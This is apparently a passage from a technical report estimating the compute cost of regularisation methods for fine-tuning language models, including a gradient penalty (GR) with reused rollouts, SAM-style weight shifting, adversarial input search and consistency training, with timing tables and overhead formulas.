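Ackermann and colleagues ran their MATH experiments on eight Nvidia GH200 GPUs, where generating the rollouts for each step took 7.4 seconds on average. An update took 60 milliseconds without GR and 150 milliseconds with it. Computing a second gradient explains a doubling of the update time, and saving, shifting and restoring the weights probably explains the rest of the increase. GR lengthened the whole step from 7.46 to 7.55 seconds, or by 1.2%.

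The 60 milliseconds is probably too short for a whole update. A forward and backward pass takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The policy had 1.5 billion weights and the batch size was 1,024. If the batch size counts rollouts, and a rollout and its prompt together averaged 300 tokens, the update needed about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. Eight of these GPUs can perform at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so the update would take at least 0.35 seconds. The 60 milliseconds may cover a single microbatch, or only the time needed to launch the work.

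What matters is the share of the step that the update takes. If an update takes a share u of each step and the penalty makes it s times slower, the whole step becomes slower by

u · (s − 1).

With the published times, u is 0.8% and s is 2.5, so GR slows each step by 1.2%. If the update really took one second, u would be 12% and GR would slow each step by about 18%, which is still modest but not negligible.

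The same formula applies when separate GPUs generate the rollouts and train the policy. If a fifth of the GPUs do the training, adding GR without slowing the run takes 30% more GPUs in total.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared total running times. The table lists the minutes until early stopping in each of the three repetitions for the 1.5-billion-weight model on AlpacaFarm.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
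|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 29.9 | 41.1 | 19.8 |
| Reference Resets | 32.9 | 35.4 | 14.8 |
| GR | 22.1 | 8.5 | 17.3 |

GR finished before the KL penalty every time, and before Reference Resets in two cases out of three. The finishing times depend mostly on how many steps each run needed. GR also used a higher learning rate than the others, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Reference Resets take no more compute per step than a KL penalty but need many more steps. In the summarisation task, 400 steps per reset worked better than 200, but the researchers found that it took too much compute.

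GR also let a small judging model match a larger one, as an earlier section described. Training took 84 minutes with GR and a 1.5-billion-weight judge, and 88 minutes without GR and with a 4-billion-weight judge. The difference is too small to matter, but it shows that using a smaller judge can make up for the time GR adds. Whether it does depends on the relative sizes of the policy and the judge, because the time GR adds grows with the size of the policy and the time the judge takes doesn't.

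### Reusing rollouts, and the cost without them

GR takes little compute in these experiments because it reuses the rollouts. It does this through *importance sampling*, which reweights each old rollout by how much more or less probable the shifted policy makes it. The reweighting takes two extra forward passes, which is less compute than generating new rollouts from the shifted policy.

Ackermann and colleagues tried all three versions on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, at four penalty strengths and with one run each. Plain reuse, which needs the least compute, had the highest best win rate at 58.4%, followed by importance sampling at 54.6% and new rollouts at 53.0%. The order changed with the penalty strength, and at the weakest penalty new rollouts did best (53.0%) and plain reuse did worst (48.7%). With single runs, it's hard to tell a real difference from noise. Shifting all the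 weights instead of only the transformer blocks also gave a lower best result, 53.6%.

Supervised fine-tuning has no rollouts to generate, so the update is the entire step and u is 100%. The same penalty that slowed a reinforcement learning step by 1.2% would then make training take 2.5 times as long. SAM has this problem in ordinary supervised training, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it:

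- *Shifting less often.* The code computes a new shift only every few updates and reuses the old direction, or no shift, in between. With a full two-gradient update every fifth step, the average work is 1.2 times that of ordinary training.
- *Using part of the batch for the shift.* SAM uses its first gradient only to choose a direction. If a quarter of the batch is enough for that, the work falls from 2 to 1.25. GR can do the same only when γ = ε, because the first gradient then cancels out of the update. Otherwise the update needs the first gradient on the whole batch.
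- *Shifting only some of the weights.* This reduces the memory and the traffic. It saves computation only if the shifted weights are in the last layers, so that the second forward pass can start partway through the network.

The maths experiments with GR used γ = ε = 0.001, so a developer could have tried the smaller first batch there. But rollout rewards are noisy, and estimating the direction from fewer rollouts makes it noisier.

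### Adversarial search

Adversarial training against input changes takes the most computation of these methods. Each search step needs a forward pass and an input-only backward pass. The final update needs the outputs for both the original and the altered input, and a full backward pass through each. With the ten search steps that Shen and colleagues used, an update takes about 8.7 times the work of an ordinary one. This was practical for them because control policies are tiny networks, and running the simulator often takes longer than training. For a language model whose updates take 12% of each training step, the formula above implies that each step would take about 92% longer.

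Using fewer search steps reduces the compute needed, and one step brings it down to 2.7. FreeLB also reduces wasted compute by collecting parameter gradients during the search, so K steps take about as much compute as K ordinary updates. Latent adversarial training can cut the compute for each search step by about half by changing the activations at the middle layer, because the change affects only the layers above it.

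The search is easy to distribute because each GPU looks for damaging changes to its own examples and shares nothing until the final gradient. If the weights are sharded, though, the GPUs also have to communicate during the search, because every pass needs all the weights. A ten-step search makes 24 passes, compared with 2 in ordinary training.

### Consistency training

After the model samples its clean answers once, BCT is supervised fine-tuning, so it runs on any standard training code. The sampling is the only extra computation.

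The methods that compare internal activations also need a forward pass on the clean prompt. With LoRA, as in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the original weights are still available for that pass, so the developer doesn't need to store a second model. If the developer trains all the weights, the clean pass needs a frozen copy, which takes 12 GB for a model with 3 billion weights.

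Because the frozen weights never change, neither do the clean activations, so the developer could compute them once and keep them on disk, but the cache can be large. In a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation vector, the activations for one token take 600 KB at 16 bits per number. A prompt of 100 tokens takes 60 MB, and 1,000 such prompts take 60 GB. For attention weights, the cache would grow with the square of the prompt's length. Repeating the clean pass adds only a third to the computation, so it is often the simpler choice.

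### Larger models

The timings above come from models with 7 billion weights or fewer. The largest models are many times bigger, and developers split both the network and the batch across GPUs. The studies described here include no timings of a Jacobian penalty, an adversarial search or GR at that scale.

The number of passes doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the estimates in the table should roughly hold for larger models. Other parts of the overhead are harder to extrapolate. The share of time spent on updates depends on the task, and it could be very small for an agent whose rollouts include long waits for tools, or large for short answers. Communication also takes a larger share of the time when the GPUs are in different machines, so GR's second exchange of weights adds more time. Finding the right penalty strength may also take several complete training runs. Ackermann and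 colleagues could keep ε at 0.001, but they had to tune γ for each model on AlpacaFarm, as they did with the KL penalty. At a large scale, a few extra runs could easily use more compute than the penalty itself.
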